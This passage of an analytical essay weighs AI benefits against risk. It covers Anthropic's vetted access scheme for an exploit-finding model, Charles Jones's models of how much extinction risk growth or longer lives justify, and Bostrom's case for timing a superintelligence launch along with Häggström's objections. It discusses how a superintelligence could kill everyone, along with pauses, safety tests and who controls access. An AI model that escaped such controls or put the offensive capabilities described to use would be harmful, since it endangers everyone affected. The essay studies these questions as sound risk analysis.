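| Rural hospital: 20,000 patients gain 1 day each | 20,000 | −30,000 | +5,000 |

Each hospital patient gains a thousand times as much as each user of the software, yet the software maker should get full access and the hospital only limited access. This is a decent justification for different levels of access, and it would also explain why Anthropic started with companies that few people would say had a strong need.

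### How the scheme compares with a drug programme

The FDA could apply the drug rule to natalizumab because five conditions held. Anthropic's scheme meets some of them better than general-purpose AI usually does.

Each approval covers a named use. Anthropic's normal biology safeguards still apply to an organisation approved for security work. A security firm needs a second approval to use the model on behalf of its clients.

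The people who benefit are also largely the people at risk. Nearly everyone who uses a computer gains when Microsoft or Apple repairs a flaw, and nearly everyone would be in danger if attackers got the model. This overlap is much greater than in xenotransplantation, though there are exceptions. A clinic with old computers that no longer receive updates, for example, is exposed to attackers but gains nothing from the repairs. As in xenotransplantation, nobody asked the people at risk for consent, but they have less reason to object when the repairs make them safer.

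Anthropic keeps records of use by default, with exceptions for some organisations, and can remove users who break the rules. It would lose much of this control if someone stole the model's weights.

The evidence on benefits and alternatives is thinner. Anthropic has counted flaws but has not counted how many attacks were prevented. Opus 4.7, a weaker model that is generally available, helped patch more than 2,100 flaws in the three weeks after Anthropic launched a security tool for business customers, mainly because companies were repairing their own code. Some applicants may therefore need staff or better procedures more than Mythos.

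### Whether companies should decide who gets access

The case for letting companies run these schemes starts with Anthropic, which voluntarily held Mythos Preview back and had partners at work before the government had settled on any policy. The developer knows the model best, sees how people use it, can cut off a user immediately, and has a strong interest in avoiding a disaster linked to its name. After the June shutdown, the government's own record is hardly reassuring.

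Anthropic made a good decision, but less careful companies don't have to follow it. Anthropic also decides who qualifies, checks the evidence, sells the product and judges whether users have broken the rules. A rejected applicant can apply again after seven days, but the programme's terms describe no appeal to anyone outside the company. By contrast, in xenotransplantation the FDA sets the rules for who may enrol, and the company that makes the organ has to follow them.

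Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described the schemes as a new centre of power. A security company with the best model may win customers from one without it, and two of the launch partners, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, are security companies. Anthropic also sells its own security tool, which runs on Mythos 5.2, but doesn't yet let other companies sell products that let customers instruct the model directly. This rule has a sound safety reason, because Anthropic couldn't tell who was giving the instructions. But it also protects Anthropic from competition, and an outsider can't tell how much each reason counted.

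OpenAI's approach is to replace personal judgment with objective tests of identity and trust. This would reduce favouritism, and Anthropic has taken a step towards it by publishing a list of the credentials it accepts. But somebody still has to decide which credentials count and how much danger is acceptable, and those decisions also affect people who will never apply for access.

Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body, with members from business and government, might eventually be the best place for this kind of work. Such a body could set the criteria and hear appeals, and leave the daily checks to the developer. The government now helps review Specialized Access applications, so the riskiest cases get a second review. That review doesn't help a small company that Anthropic has turned down for a lower level of access.

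### When other developers catch up

A head start is useful only if defenders fix flaws before attackers get a similar model. Anthropic's lead was short. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, less than five months after Glasswing began, announced that OpenAI's own model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. OpenAI delayed parts of the release, strengthened its safeguards and at first limited advanced security work to a small group of testers. By about the same time, maintainers had fixed only 202 of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported.

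Two careful companies can each restrict access only to their own models. The scheme would be much less effective if a developer published the weights of an equally capable model, because attackers could then remove its safeguards and use it without being vetted.

At that point the argument for restricting Mythos would mostly reverse. Giving it to one more hospital would add little danger, because anyone who wanted to misuse such a model could already get one. Refusing the hospital access would leave it with worse tools than its attackers.

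Anthropic has loosened its access rules in stages, from about 50 organisations in April to individual applicants by October. That may have been right, as its safeguards improved and rival models appeared. But a company that wants more customers can always say that its competitors are about to catch up. That claim would be easier to trust if an independent tester first compared the restricted model with the models attackers could already use.

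## Jones's model of how much extinction risk AI growth is worth

Anthropic could decide who used Mythos, but some researchers worry about an AI capable enough to kill everyone, including people who never use it. The same AI might also make the world much richer and cure common diseases. The "patient" is then all of humanity, and most of the people who would benefit from the AI are also at risk from it.

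In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Charles Jones, a Stanford economist who studies growth, calculated how large a risk of extinction such benefits could justify. He found that the kind of benefit matters as well as its size. In most versions of his model, people as rich as today's Americans should accept only a small risk in return for more goods, but a much larger one for longer lives.

### The cutoff risk

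Suppose someone who decides on behalf of everyone (economists call this person a social planner) can release an AI or refuse it. If the AI goes well, the future is better, but there is a one-time chance p that it kills everyone immediately. Jones gives death a value of zero, so the planner should release the AI if

(1 − p) × value of the future with AI > value of the future without it

The highest acceptable risk is therefore

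p* = 1 − (value without AI ÷ value with AI)

If AI would make the future 25% more valuable, the planner should accept a risk of up to 20%. If it would double the value, the limit is 50%.

To value the future, Jones uses a utility function, which converts what a person consumes in a year into well-being. An extra $1,000 helps a poor person more than a rich one, so the curve flattens as consumption rises. A number called γ (gamma) sets how quickly it flattens. If c is consumption and today's US average counts as 1, the well-being from a year of life is

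- 6 + log c, if γ = 1 (known as log utility)
- 7 − 1/c, if γ = 2
- 6.5 − 1/(2c²), if γ = 3

All three give 6 at today's consumption. Jones chose that number because US policymakers value an average life at about $10 million. Spread over 40 remaining years, that is $250,000 a year, or about six times average consumption. The formulas diverge as people get richer:

| Consumption | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
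|---|---|---|---|
| Today's US average | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Twice as much | 6.7 | 6.5 | 6.4 |
| Ten times as much | 8.3 | 6.9 | 6.5 |
| Unlimited | No limit | 7 | 6.5 |

When γ is 2 or 3, well-being has a ceiling, and Americans are already so close to it that no amount of extra wealth could make a year of their lives 20% better.

### How long to run a dangerous AI

In the simple version of the model, the planner chooses how many years to run the AI. Each year of use increases consumption at rate g and adds a chance δ of extinction. Jones assumes that all the growth and danger arrive at once, and that the economy doesn't grow without AI.

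Let v be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. One more year of AI costs δ × v in expected lost life and gains g in extra consumption. The planner should therefore keep going until

v = g ÷ δ

Today v is 6. As people get richer, v rises because they value each extra dollar less and so would give up more dollars for a year of life. It rises slowly with log utility (v = 6 + log c) and quickly with γ = 2 (v = 7c − 1).

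If AI brings 10% growth and a 1% risk each year, the planner should stop when v reaches 10:

| γ | Rise in consumption | Years of AI | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55-fold | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 57% | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 27% | 2.4 | 2% |

With log utility, the planner accepts a one in three chance of ending humanity. But if the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, g ÷ δ is only 5. That is below today's v of 6, so the planner should never switch the AI on for any of these values of γ. Jones says he made up both risk figures as illustrations.

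### More goods compared with longer lives

Jones's richer version leaves out the annual risk and solves directly for the cutoff p*. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which implies a life expectancy of 100 years. With AI, consumption grows by 10% a year. AI may also halve the death rate, which would raise life expectancy to 200 years.

The table gives the highest acceptable one-time risk of extinction. Jones reports the figures in the columns for growth alone and for both benefits, except those in the row for γ = 1.5. The other figures come from applying his formula to the remaining cases.

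| γ | Faster growth only | Halved death rate only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost log utility) | 35.0% | 28.3% | 57.2% |
| 1.5 | 10.3% | 26.5% | 33.7% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 25.8% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 25.4% | 26.5% |

The cutoff for growth depends heavily on γ, while the cutoff for longer lives hardly changes with it. Jones discounts future years slightly, which makes a life with a 1% yearly chance of death worth 50 years and one with a 0.5% chance worth 67. Trading 50 years for a chance at 67 is worthwhile if the chance of losing everything is below 25%. The value of goods doesn't enter that calculation.

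Jones calculates that even infinite consumption would raise the growth-only cutoff to only 7.1% for γ = 2 and 2.6% for γ = 3. In a 2025 talk, *AI and Economic Growth*, he explained that he didn't need another iPhone but did need more days to enjoy his life. If AI can prevent cancer and heart disease, the choice becomes "lives versus lives" rather than lives versus goods.

The figures above come from Jones's 2023 working paper, and his later figures differ. According to his July 2025 slides, the cutoffs in the published article, *The AI Dilemma* (Jones 2024), are 33% for log utility, 2% or less for γ of 2 or 3, and 25% when AI also halves the death rate, even for γ = 3. In the 2025 talk, he put the growth-only cutoff at 2% for γ = 2 and 0.5% for γ = 3. In every version, cures raise the cutoff a great deal when γ is 2 or 3.

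The right value of γ is disputed. The forum post *Modifying Jones AI Dilemma Model* puts the measured value at around 1.5, which would make the growth-only cutoff about 10% in the 2023 model. Jones doubts that log utility describes people well, since he would never take a one in three risk himself.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach far stricter limits than Jones for moderate γ. With 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, their planner accepts a 45% risk under log utility but only 0.28% when γ is 1.5. Most of the difference from Jones comes from how they value life. Their results imply that a year of life at γ = 1.5 is worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with 6 in Jones's model. Few people behave as if the higher figure were true, so Jones's cutoffs are probably the better guide for moderate γ.

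### Why trivial benefits buy so little risk

The model supports treating grave and trivial needs differently even when the risk is extinction. With γ = 2, reducing the death rate by just a tenth, from 1% to 0.9%, justifies an extinction risk of about 5%, slightly more than the planner would accept for a fivefold increase in the growth rate.

This resembles the drug rule. Jones recalls that his best early use of ChatGPT was writing a birthday card to his mother-in-law. An AI that only made such tasks easier would justify almost no risk of catastrophe, even if billions of people used it. In the model, a larger population doesn't raise the cutoff, because each additional person who gains a little convenience also risks dying.

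Cures developed by AI could change whether the risk is worth taking. In a survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Taken at face value, those risks are too high to accept for growth alone if γ is 2 or more, but well below the cutoff if AI also halves the death rate.

But a developer shouldn't be able to claim the value of every future cure for each model it releases. Only the extra benefit from taking that particular risk counts. If a narrower, safer system could find the same cures, they don't justify releasing a dangerous general one.

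Poverty also raises the tolerable risk. When the annual risk is 2% and γ is 2, an average American should refuse the AI. But someone who consumes half as much has a v of only 2.5, and should want to run it for about five years, at a total risk of roughly 10%. That person's need is more serious, which would count under the drug rule, but running the AI would also endanger the American who refused.

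### One planner for eight billion people

Jones's planner treats everyone as identical. In his talk, he said that everyone would accept the larger risk for longer lives "if we're all identical", but people differ. By the same arithmetic, a patient who cares only about their own survival, and whose yearly chance of dying AI could cut from 50% to 1%, should accept a 96% risk of extinction. A healthy person gains much less. Averaging their answers would give one cutoff, but neither of them would have a way to refuse the risk.

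The model also assumes that AI's benefits reach everyone. If only a few countries got the cures, people elsewhere would be third parties who face the danger without the benefits, much like people in countries where nobody can get a pig kidney.

Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders or heads of AI companies, rather than a planner, to make the choice in practice, and think their careers suggest an unusually high tolerance for risk. Jones had a similar concern about entrepreneurs, according to *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from SIEPR, his research institute at Stanford. If a chief executive has nearly log utility and everyone else has a γ of 2, the executive would accept a 35% risk for growth for which the others would accept only 4.9%.

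### Extinction and ordinary deaths

In the model, a 10% chance that everyone dies is as bad as the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people find extinction worse, and treating it as worse would lower the cutoffs. He defends the assumption from the individual's point of view, since a person's chance of dying is 10% either way.

But if 10% of people die, the survivors can have children and carry on their work, whereas nobody can after extinction. Growiec and Prettner argue that humanity might therefore accept a lower risk of extinction than the risk of death individuals accept for themselves.

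Giving future people more weight can lower or raise the cutoff, depending on what AI does. If AI brings only wealth, the cutoff falls towards zero, because extinction would destroy so many later lives. If AI halves the death rate, the cutoff in one of Jones's examples rises above 90%, partly because he keeps the birth rate fixed, so longer lives make the population grow faster forever.

Jones also gives an example without that growth, in which the same number of people are born each year and AI doubles their lifespans. A planner who doesn't discount the future should then accept an extinction risk of up to 50%. But this treats a larger population living longer lives as compensation for the chance that there will be no people at all. Someone who thinks humanity's survival has value of its own can reject that trade without rejecting the point about consumption.

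### If the growth or the cures don't arrive

Jones assumes 10% growth to see what would follow from an extraordinarily useful AI. In his later *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he argues that tasks AI can't yet do will hold back the rest of the economy, which is a reason to expect slower growth for some time. A desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times as productive. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) draws its title's conclusion from Jones's arguments.

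If AI raised growth from 2% to 3% instead of 10%, the cutoff for γ = 2 would fall from 4.9% to 1.5%, but the danger might not fall with it. Jones warns that the same dependence on a few essential tasks could bring harm sooner, because an attacker needs to damage only one of them, such as the financial system.

The cures are also an assumption, and nobody has evidence comparable to a drug trial that a future AI would double life expectancy. If AI were certain to bring 10% growth but had only a 10% chance of halving the death rate, the cutoff for γ = 2 would be 8%. It would be 19% if that chance were 50%, and 29% if the cures were certain.

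A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x risk vs growth* objected that numbers add nothing when so many inputs are unknown or matters of opinion. That is a fair criticism of any single cutoff. But the difference between the columns for growth and for cures doesn't depend on a precise estimate of the danger, and its size would be hard to see without the calculation.

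### Waiting for a safer AI

The drug rule permits less risk when patients have good alternatives. Jones's simple model leaves out two alternatives, growing the economy without AI and making the AI safer before using it. Tom Houlden added both to the model in an Effective Altruism Forum post, *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*.

Houlden let consumption grow by 2% a year whenever the AI was off. With nearly log utility, 10% growth from AI and a 1% annual risk, the optimal time to run the AI fell from 37 years to 15, which cut the total risk from about 31% to 14%. In another case, the planner no longer used the AI at all. The effect was modest in most other cases, particularly where AI brought 30% growth, far more than the 2% available without it.

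Houlden found that a six-month pause that lowered the annual risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9% usually made people worse off because it delayed growth. The pause helped only when γ was low and either the planner cared a lot about the future or the pause lowered the risk to 0.9%. In the best case, it improved the value of the future by 3.27%, while the losses were around 0.4%.

Houlden then let the planner choose the length of the pause, with the annual risk falling by about 10% or 20% for each year of waiting. In one case it was best to wait 5 years, which cut the annual risk from 1% to 0.6%, and in another 13 years, which cut it to 0.27%. In most cases in the original calculation, it was best not to pause. But in August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code, and correcting it revealed further cases in which pausing was worthwhile.

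These pauses remove only part of the danger, and the AI brings no cures. Jones's richer model gives a clearer answer for a wait that would make the AI completely safe. With γ = 2 and both benefits, the planner accepts a risk of up to 29% when the choice is AI now or never. If the planner could instead have the same AI without the risk in five years, the cutoff falls to about 3%. It is about 6% for a ten-year wait and about 10% for a twenty-year wait. The cures are just as valuable as before, but the cutoffs are lower because refusing the risk now only delays them.

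The extinction risk of 25% or more that Jones's planner accepts for longer lives applies only if there is no safer way to get them. Jones notes that it may be best to wait until the risk can't be reduced any further, and only then use his cutoffs. But waiting makes AI safer only if somebody does safety work during the pause, as Houlden points out.

### Paying to reduce the risk

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) assumes that companies will build advanced AI anyway and calculates how much it would be worth spending to make the AI less dangerous. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to the average American, which is more than a year of US economic output per person. The calculation counts only people alive today.

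The calculation also has to allow for spending that doesn't work. In Jones's main example, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone in ten years' time, and safety work could remove at most half of that risk. Spending a year's national output would remove half of the removable part. Even so, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of output every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

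Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions about the risk, the value of life and the effectiveness of safety work. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of output and was at least 1% in about 65% of the simulations. It was zero in a third of them, because the risk was very small or the spending did too little to reduce it.

He compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of output in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of people. The comparison is loose, since nobody chose 4% as the best amount to give up, and officials knew more about slowing a virus than anyone knows about controlling a superhuman AI. But in his 2025 talk, Jones guessed that the world spent perhaps $1 billion a year on AI safety, and thought $100 billion, or about 0.3% of US output, would be easy to justify.

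AI companies have little reason to spend that much themselves, because each would pay the full cost of its own caution while everyone shared the benefit. A company may also think that stopping is pointless if its competitors continue, as Gilson (2026) reports from an interview with Jones. Jones suggests taxing the chips used to train AI, perhaps at ten times their price, and spending the revenue on safety research. He accepts that this would delay cures for cancer but thinks the delay would be worth it.

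## Bostrom's comparison of superintelligence to risky surgery

Jones's planner accepts a large risk of extinction mainly when AI also lengthens people's lives. The philosopher Nick Bostrom considers a far larger gain in lifespan and finds far larger risks acceptable. In the working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) thinks building superintelligence, an AI much more capable than any human, is more like "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal" than like Russian roulette, the popular comparison. The condition is ordinary mortality. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone else will eventually die too.

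Bostrom imagines a patient with advanced heart disease. Without a bypass operation, the patient may live several more months, with a small but growing chance each day of a fatal heart attack. The operation carries a much higher risk of death today, but if it succeeds, the patient would gain many healthy years. Whether to operate, and when, depends on how much the patient values those later years and whether a better surgeon will soon be available.

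Bostrom's argument applies the drug rule to all of humanity. The need is as grave as possible, and no treatment stops ageing, so people should tolerate a great deal of risk. But the FDA would also want evidence that the treatment works, and Bostrom assumes that a superintelligence could cure ageing if it didn't kill everyone.

The paper counts only the interests of people alive today, which philosophers call a person-affecting perspective. This is a surprising choice for Bostrom, whose earlier work did much to persuade people that extinction matters because of the future generations it would prevent. He leaves the interests of those generations for later work, and states that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

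### Launching now or never

In the simplest model, the only choices are to launch a superintelligence immediately or never. Bostrom puts average remaining life at 40 years, which is roughly the world's life expectancy of 73 minus its median age of just over 30. If the launch succeeds, he assumes everyone will have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old forever, about 0.07% a year, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years.

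If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. If success brought only 60 years of life instead of 40, the limit would fall to 33%.

Bostrom also gives a general formula that includes quality of life. Launching is better than never launching if

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) ÷ (q₁ × m₀)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate without superintelligence (1 in 40) and m₁ is the rate after a successful launch. The quality of a year of life is q₀ before the launch and q₁ after it. The formula gives these limits:

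| Quality of life after success | 60 years of life | 1,400 years of life |
|---|---|---|
| The same as now | 33% | 97% |
| Twice as good | 67% | 98.6% |
| Ten times as good | 93% | 99.7% |

Jones would probably question the lower rows for people who are already rich, because extra wealth adds little to their well-being in most versions of his model. Most of the improvement would have to come from something else, such as better health.

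The 97% figure also depends on people caring as much about the year 3300 as about next year. Bostrom drops this assumption in his later models. At a discount rate of 3% a year, 40 years of expected life are worth about 18 years today, and 1,400 years are worth only about 33. At the same rate, applying his formulas to the choice between now and never gives a limit of 44%, or 72% if life also becomes twice as good.

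Bostrom also notes that few people would accept a coin flip that would either double their remaining lifespan or kill them immediately. He accounts for this aversion to risk by counting each additional year of life slightly less than the one before. With his middle setting, the highest acceptable risk falls from 72% to 61%, which is still enormous but far below 97%.

### How long to wait for a safer launch

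A heart patient might postpone surgery because surgeons are getting better at it. Each year in Bostrom's timing model, safety research similarly reduces the risk of catastrophe by a fixed percentage, but 2.5% of people die from ordinary causes.

If the risk today is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, waiting one year removes about 2 percentage points of risk. But each person has a 2.5% chance of dying during that year, and so of missing a launch that had an 80% chance of success. That loss is also about 2 points, so waiting brings almost no benefit. If the risk starts at 50%, the first year removes 5 points and the loss is only about 1.25, so waiting is clearly worthwhile.

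More exactly, and without discounting, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

where r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk (about 0.105 for a fall of 10% a year). In that case, people should launch once the risk is down to 19%. Starting from 50%, this takes 9.4 years, and about a fifth of the people now alive would die in the meantime. Average life expectancy would still rise from 700 years to about 910, because the launch would be so much safer.

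Here are the best waiting times for several cases, calculated from Bostrom's formulas:

| Risk today | Yearly fall in risk | No discounting | 3% discount rate | 3% discount rate, life twice as good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | No wait | No wait | No wait |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years | No wait |
| 50% | 1% | No wait | 29 years | No wait |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years |
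| 50% | 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years |

The longest waits make sense when safety improves at a moderate rate. If it improves very quickly, a short wait is enough, and if it improves very slowly, waiting achieves little, so people may as well launch while they are alive to benefit.

Discounting usually favours a later launch, since distant centuries count for less while the danger of dying soon counts almost in full. The prospect of a better life afterwards favours an earlier launch, because people live less well while they wait. If the improvement is large enough, a higher discount rate even brings the best launch date forward. But even an unlimited improvement doesn't always justify launching at once, because it also makes surviving to enjoy it more important. With a 50% risk that falls by a tenth each year and a 3% discount rate, the best wait would still be 3.6 years if life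 afterwards were infinitely good.

In the third row, though, a modest change to the discount rate moves the answer from an immediate launch to a 29-year wait, and a change to the quality of life moves it back. Nobody knows the right value for either, or for the risk itself. The formulas are therefore useful for showing whether each consideration favors launching earlier or later, but not for setting a launch date.

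### Fast development followed by a short pause

Bostrom expects safety research to make moderate progress before a superintelligence exists, because researchers can only study weaker systems until then. Once they have one, they can run it under controlled conditions, look for faults and use it to help with their work. He expects rapid gains for a few weeks or months, then slower ones as researchers run out of easy problems.

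An example with invented numbers shows why this leads to a short pause. Suppose a finished system has a 20% chance of killing everyone. Researchers can reduce the risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first three months, 25% a year for the next twelve, and 5% a year after that. By the formula above, waiting is worthwhile if the risk is over 2% in the first period, 8% in the second, and 32% in the third. The risk falls to about 15% after three months and 11% after fifteen. Since 11% is below the third period's threshold, people should launch at that point.

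In Bostrom's scenarios, the best pause is often between a few months and a few years. In some of them, people should also speed up the earlier stage of development to reach the productive period sooner. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

This advice depends on the burst of progress at the end. Researchers plausibly learn most from the actual system, but nobody has measured how much safer they could make a superintelligence in three months. The pause would also come when the system was most valuable and its developers had the strongest reasons to cut the pause short.

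Bostrom adds safety tests in another version. At the start of the pause, the risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Researchers run a test each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth, and a system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. By the first test, the average risk is 40%. A pass lowers the estimate to about 24% and a failure raises it to about 64%. The best plan is to launch early if the system keeps passing and to continue the safety work if it keeps failing. Basing the launch on test results is closer to how the FDA works than setting a fixed date, although a test this weak would often pass a very dangerous system.

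Bostrom worries that a badly managed pause could do more harm than good. Development might move to less careful countries or into secret military programmes. Computers would keep improving, so progress could be dangerously sudden when the pause ended. A temporary ban might become permanent, or governments might build an oppressive system to enforce it.

Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses up its lead, because such a pause ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But it could be very short. Anthropic's lead with Mythos lasted less than five months. A longer pause would need an agreement between developers or governments, which would carry many of the dangers he lists.

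### Patients with different amounts of time left

A single launch date can't suit everyone. Consider three people facing a 50% risk that falls by a tenth each year. By Bostrom's formula without discounting, they should want different things:

| Remaining life without superintelligence | Highest risk at which to launch | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 65% | None |
| 40 years | 19% | 9.4 years |
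| 60 years | 13% | 12.7 years |

These limits rise with the severity of need, as they do for drugs. But a superintelligence that might kill everyone can't be approved only for the people who need it most, so the person with 5 years left can't have the operation unless the other two undergo it as well.

Bostrom acknowledges this conflict. People who are old, ill or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch because they have less to lose and less time left to wait. He adds that many theories of fairness give extra weight to the worst off, which would bring the best date forward for society as a whole.

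Bostrom rejects the "full cup" view, on which the old have already had their share of life and years beyond about 70 add little. That view would favour the young and justify a much longer wait. He rejects it partly because old age is unpleasant today for reasons that a superintelligence might remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This shows that very old people value their lives. It also suggests that they are reluctant to give up the life they have for a better one, which is part of what the launch would require of them.

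The models assume that everyone shares in the benefits, and Bostrom leaves most other questions of distribution aside. If only a tenth of humanity got the 1,400 years and everyone else still got 40, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years. The simple model would still allow a risk of up to 77%, even though nine in ten people would face that risk and gain nothing.

### Consent to the operation

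Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who has long admired Bostrom's work, objects in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom never mentions consent, which a surgeon needs from the patient. Häggström accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, which even he thinks may be too much. But he wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds a superintelligence.

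A majority vote would be much better than a decision by one company, but it would still let most people risk the lives of the rest. Transplanting animal organs into people raises a smaller version of this problem, where even a patient's household cannot veto the operation.

Bostrom could reply that people dying of cancer never agreed to a ban on superintelligence, and that they may die waiting for a vote. So every option harms somebody who didn't choose it. But the options are not equivalent, because a ban leaves those patients with the disease they already have, whereas a failed launch kills healthy people who wanted no part in it. Doctors may not operate on one person without that person's permission in order to save another, even when the expected benefit outweighs the harm.

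### Children and future generations

Bostrom also considers people's concern for their relatives. A grandmother might want a later launch for the sake of her grandchildren, but they might want an earlier one for her sake, and he thinks these preferences roughly cancel out.

Häggström replies that this calculation covers only people who are already alive. He cares about future generations and thinks many others do too, so leaving those generations out misrepresents the wishes of the people the calculation is supposed to serve.

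The effect of including them could be very large. In the simple model, suppose that each person also values humanity's survival as much as some number of extra years of their own life. These limits assume that humanity would survive without superintelligence:

| Value of humanity's survival, in years of one's own life | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| 0 | 97% |
| 1,400 | 49% |
| 14,000 | 9% |
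| 140,000 | 1% |

Bostrom would object to that assumption, because he thinks humanity also faces other dangers that a superintelligence could remove. If humanity had a 10% chance of dying out without superintelligence, and success eliminated that danger, the limit in the third row would rise from 9% to about 18%. Even so, a person who cares a lot about the future should be far more cautious than the simple model implies. Bostrom notes that from a perspective that includes future generations, very long delays can in theory be best if they make extinction less likely.

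Häggström regards the restriction to existing people as a "deniability clause". If anyone calls the conclusions reckless, Bostrom can answer that they are only what follows from one perspective. Häggström thinks researchers are responsible for what they choose to publish first, and fears that heads of AI companies will use the paper to justify going faster.

In online discussion of the paper, Bostrom has said that he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He thinks it may be part of a more complicated view, and that philosophers should work out what each part implies. That is a normal way to do philosophy, and the abstract states the perspective. But he also writes in his conclusion, without that qualification, that the right analogy is surgery, not Russian roulette. Readers could easily miss how much this conclusion depends on leaving out future people.

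### Killing 97% of people to extend the lives of the rest

In a footnote, Bostrom says that the probability of doom can also stand for the share of humanity that a launch is expected to kill. If a launch would certainly kill 97% of people and give the other 3% a lifespan of 1,400 years, average life expectancy would be 42 years, compared with 40 without the launch. On this reading, the launch passes the same test as a 97% chance of extinction, even though almost everyone would call it mass murder.

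As with Jones's model, anyone who cares about humanity's future should think the gamble with extinction even worse, since the surviving 3% could rebuild.

Bostrom has answered this objection too. He says the simple model shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, and that raising life expectancy doesn't make the risk acceptable. He adds that his later models include more of what matters. He also suggests that killing a random group of people may be wrong in a way that allowing technology to advance is not. Survivors and victims would also end up with very unequal lives, which some people object to even if everyone started with the same chance.

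His first answer is fair, since critics often quote the 97% as if he had recommended it. The second is weaker, because people who launch a system they expect to kill billions are doing more than standing aside. The later models have the same problem. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the undiscounted timing model leads to a launch at a 19% risk of extinction. The same arithmetic makes it just as good to launch a system certain to kill 19% of the people alive.

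### Ordinary medicine as an alternative

The alternative to a superintelligence might be medicine that slows ageing, developed by human scientists or with weaker AI.

Bostrom agrees that this would make a longer wait worthwhile, even if the treatment were only on its way. For example, if the rate of age-related decline were to drop by 90% within five years, he thinks it might then make sense to wait 50 years. Under his undiscounted formula, with a 50% initial risk that falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is 9.4 years at today's death rate. It would be about 15 years if medicine halved the death rate and about 32 years if it cut the rate by nine-tenths.

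But he doesn't estimate how likely such medicine is. He varies the death rate in some scenarios, but his main results assume it stays constant until launch. That assumption may be reasonable for the next few years, since new treatments need long trials and take time to reach most of the world. It is harder to defend over several decades, particularly if AI short of superintelligence speeds up medical research. Bostrom has since said that ageing research has been slow so far, but that progress there would be a good reason to wait.

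If weaker AI could deliver most of the extra years, the case for surgery would largely disappear.

### How much risk the public would accept

Häggström guesses that most ordinary people, if asked what risk of an AI apocalypse they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, would reject even 1% and think the question absurd. Some evidence from Australia supports this, although the benefit on offer was much smaller.

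Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, describes a survey of 933 Australians. Half of them would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. In Bostrom's simple model, the 20 extra years alone justify a risk of up to 33%.

Four in five respondents would also support a 10-year delay in advanced AI if it cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority supported delays of as long as 50 years. In Bostrom's undiscounted model, the 10-year delay would be a bad mistake. It would lower average life expectancy from 1,330 years to about 1,090, because more than a fifth of the people now alive would die before the launch.

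Bostrom explains such differences by noting that people's stated preferences need not match their interests. They may misjudge how dangerous AI is or how good life could become, and they may also care about their grandchildren or generations not yet born. Caring about later generations isn't a mistake, though, and it supports Häggström's complaint that the models leave out things people value.

However, the conflicting surveys of people with MS suggest that answers to hypothetical questions are a poor guide to exact numbers. The Australians may also have doubted that AI would bring the benefits. Their answers are at least recent, since the researchers compiled their technical report in November 2025, according to the University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026).

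The survey also raises a problem with the surgery analogy that better estimates of risk wouldn't solve. Patients usually choose a surgeon they trust, but only 23% of the Australians trusted technology companies to make AI safe. Noetel also reports that 94% expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation.
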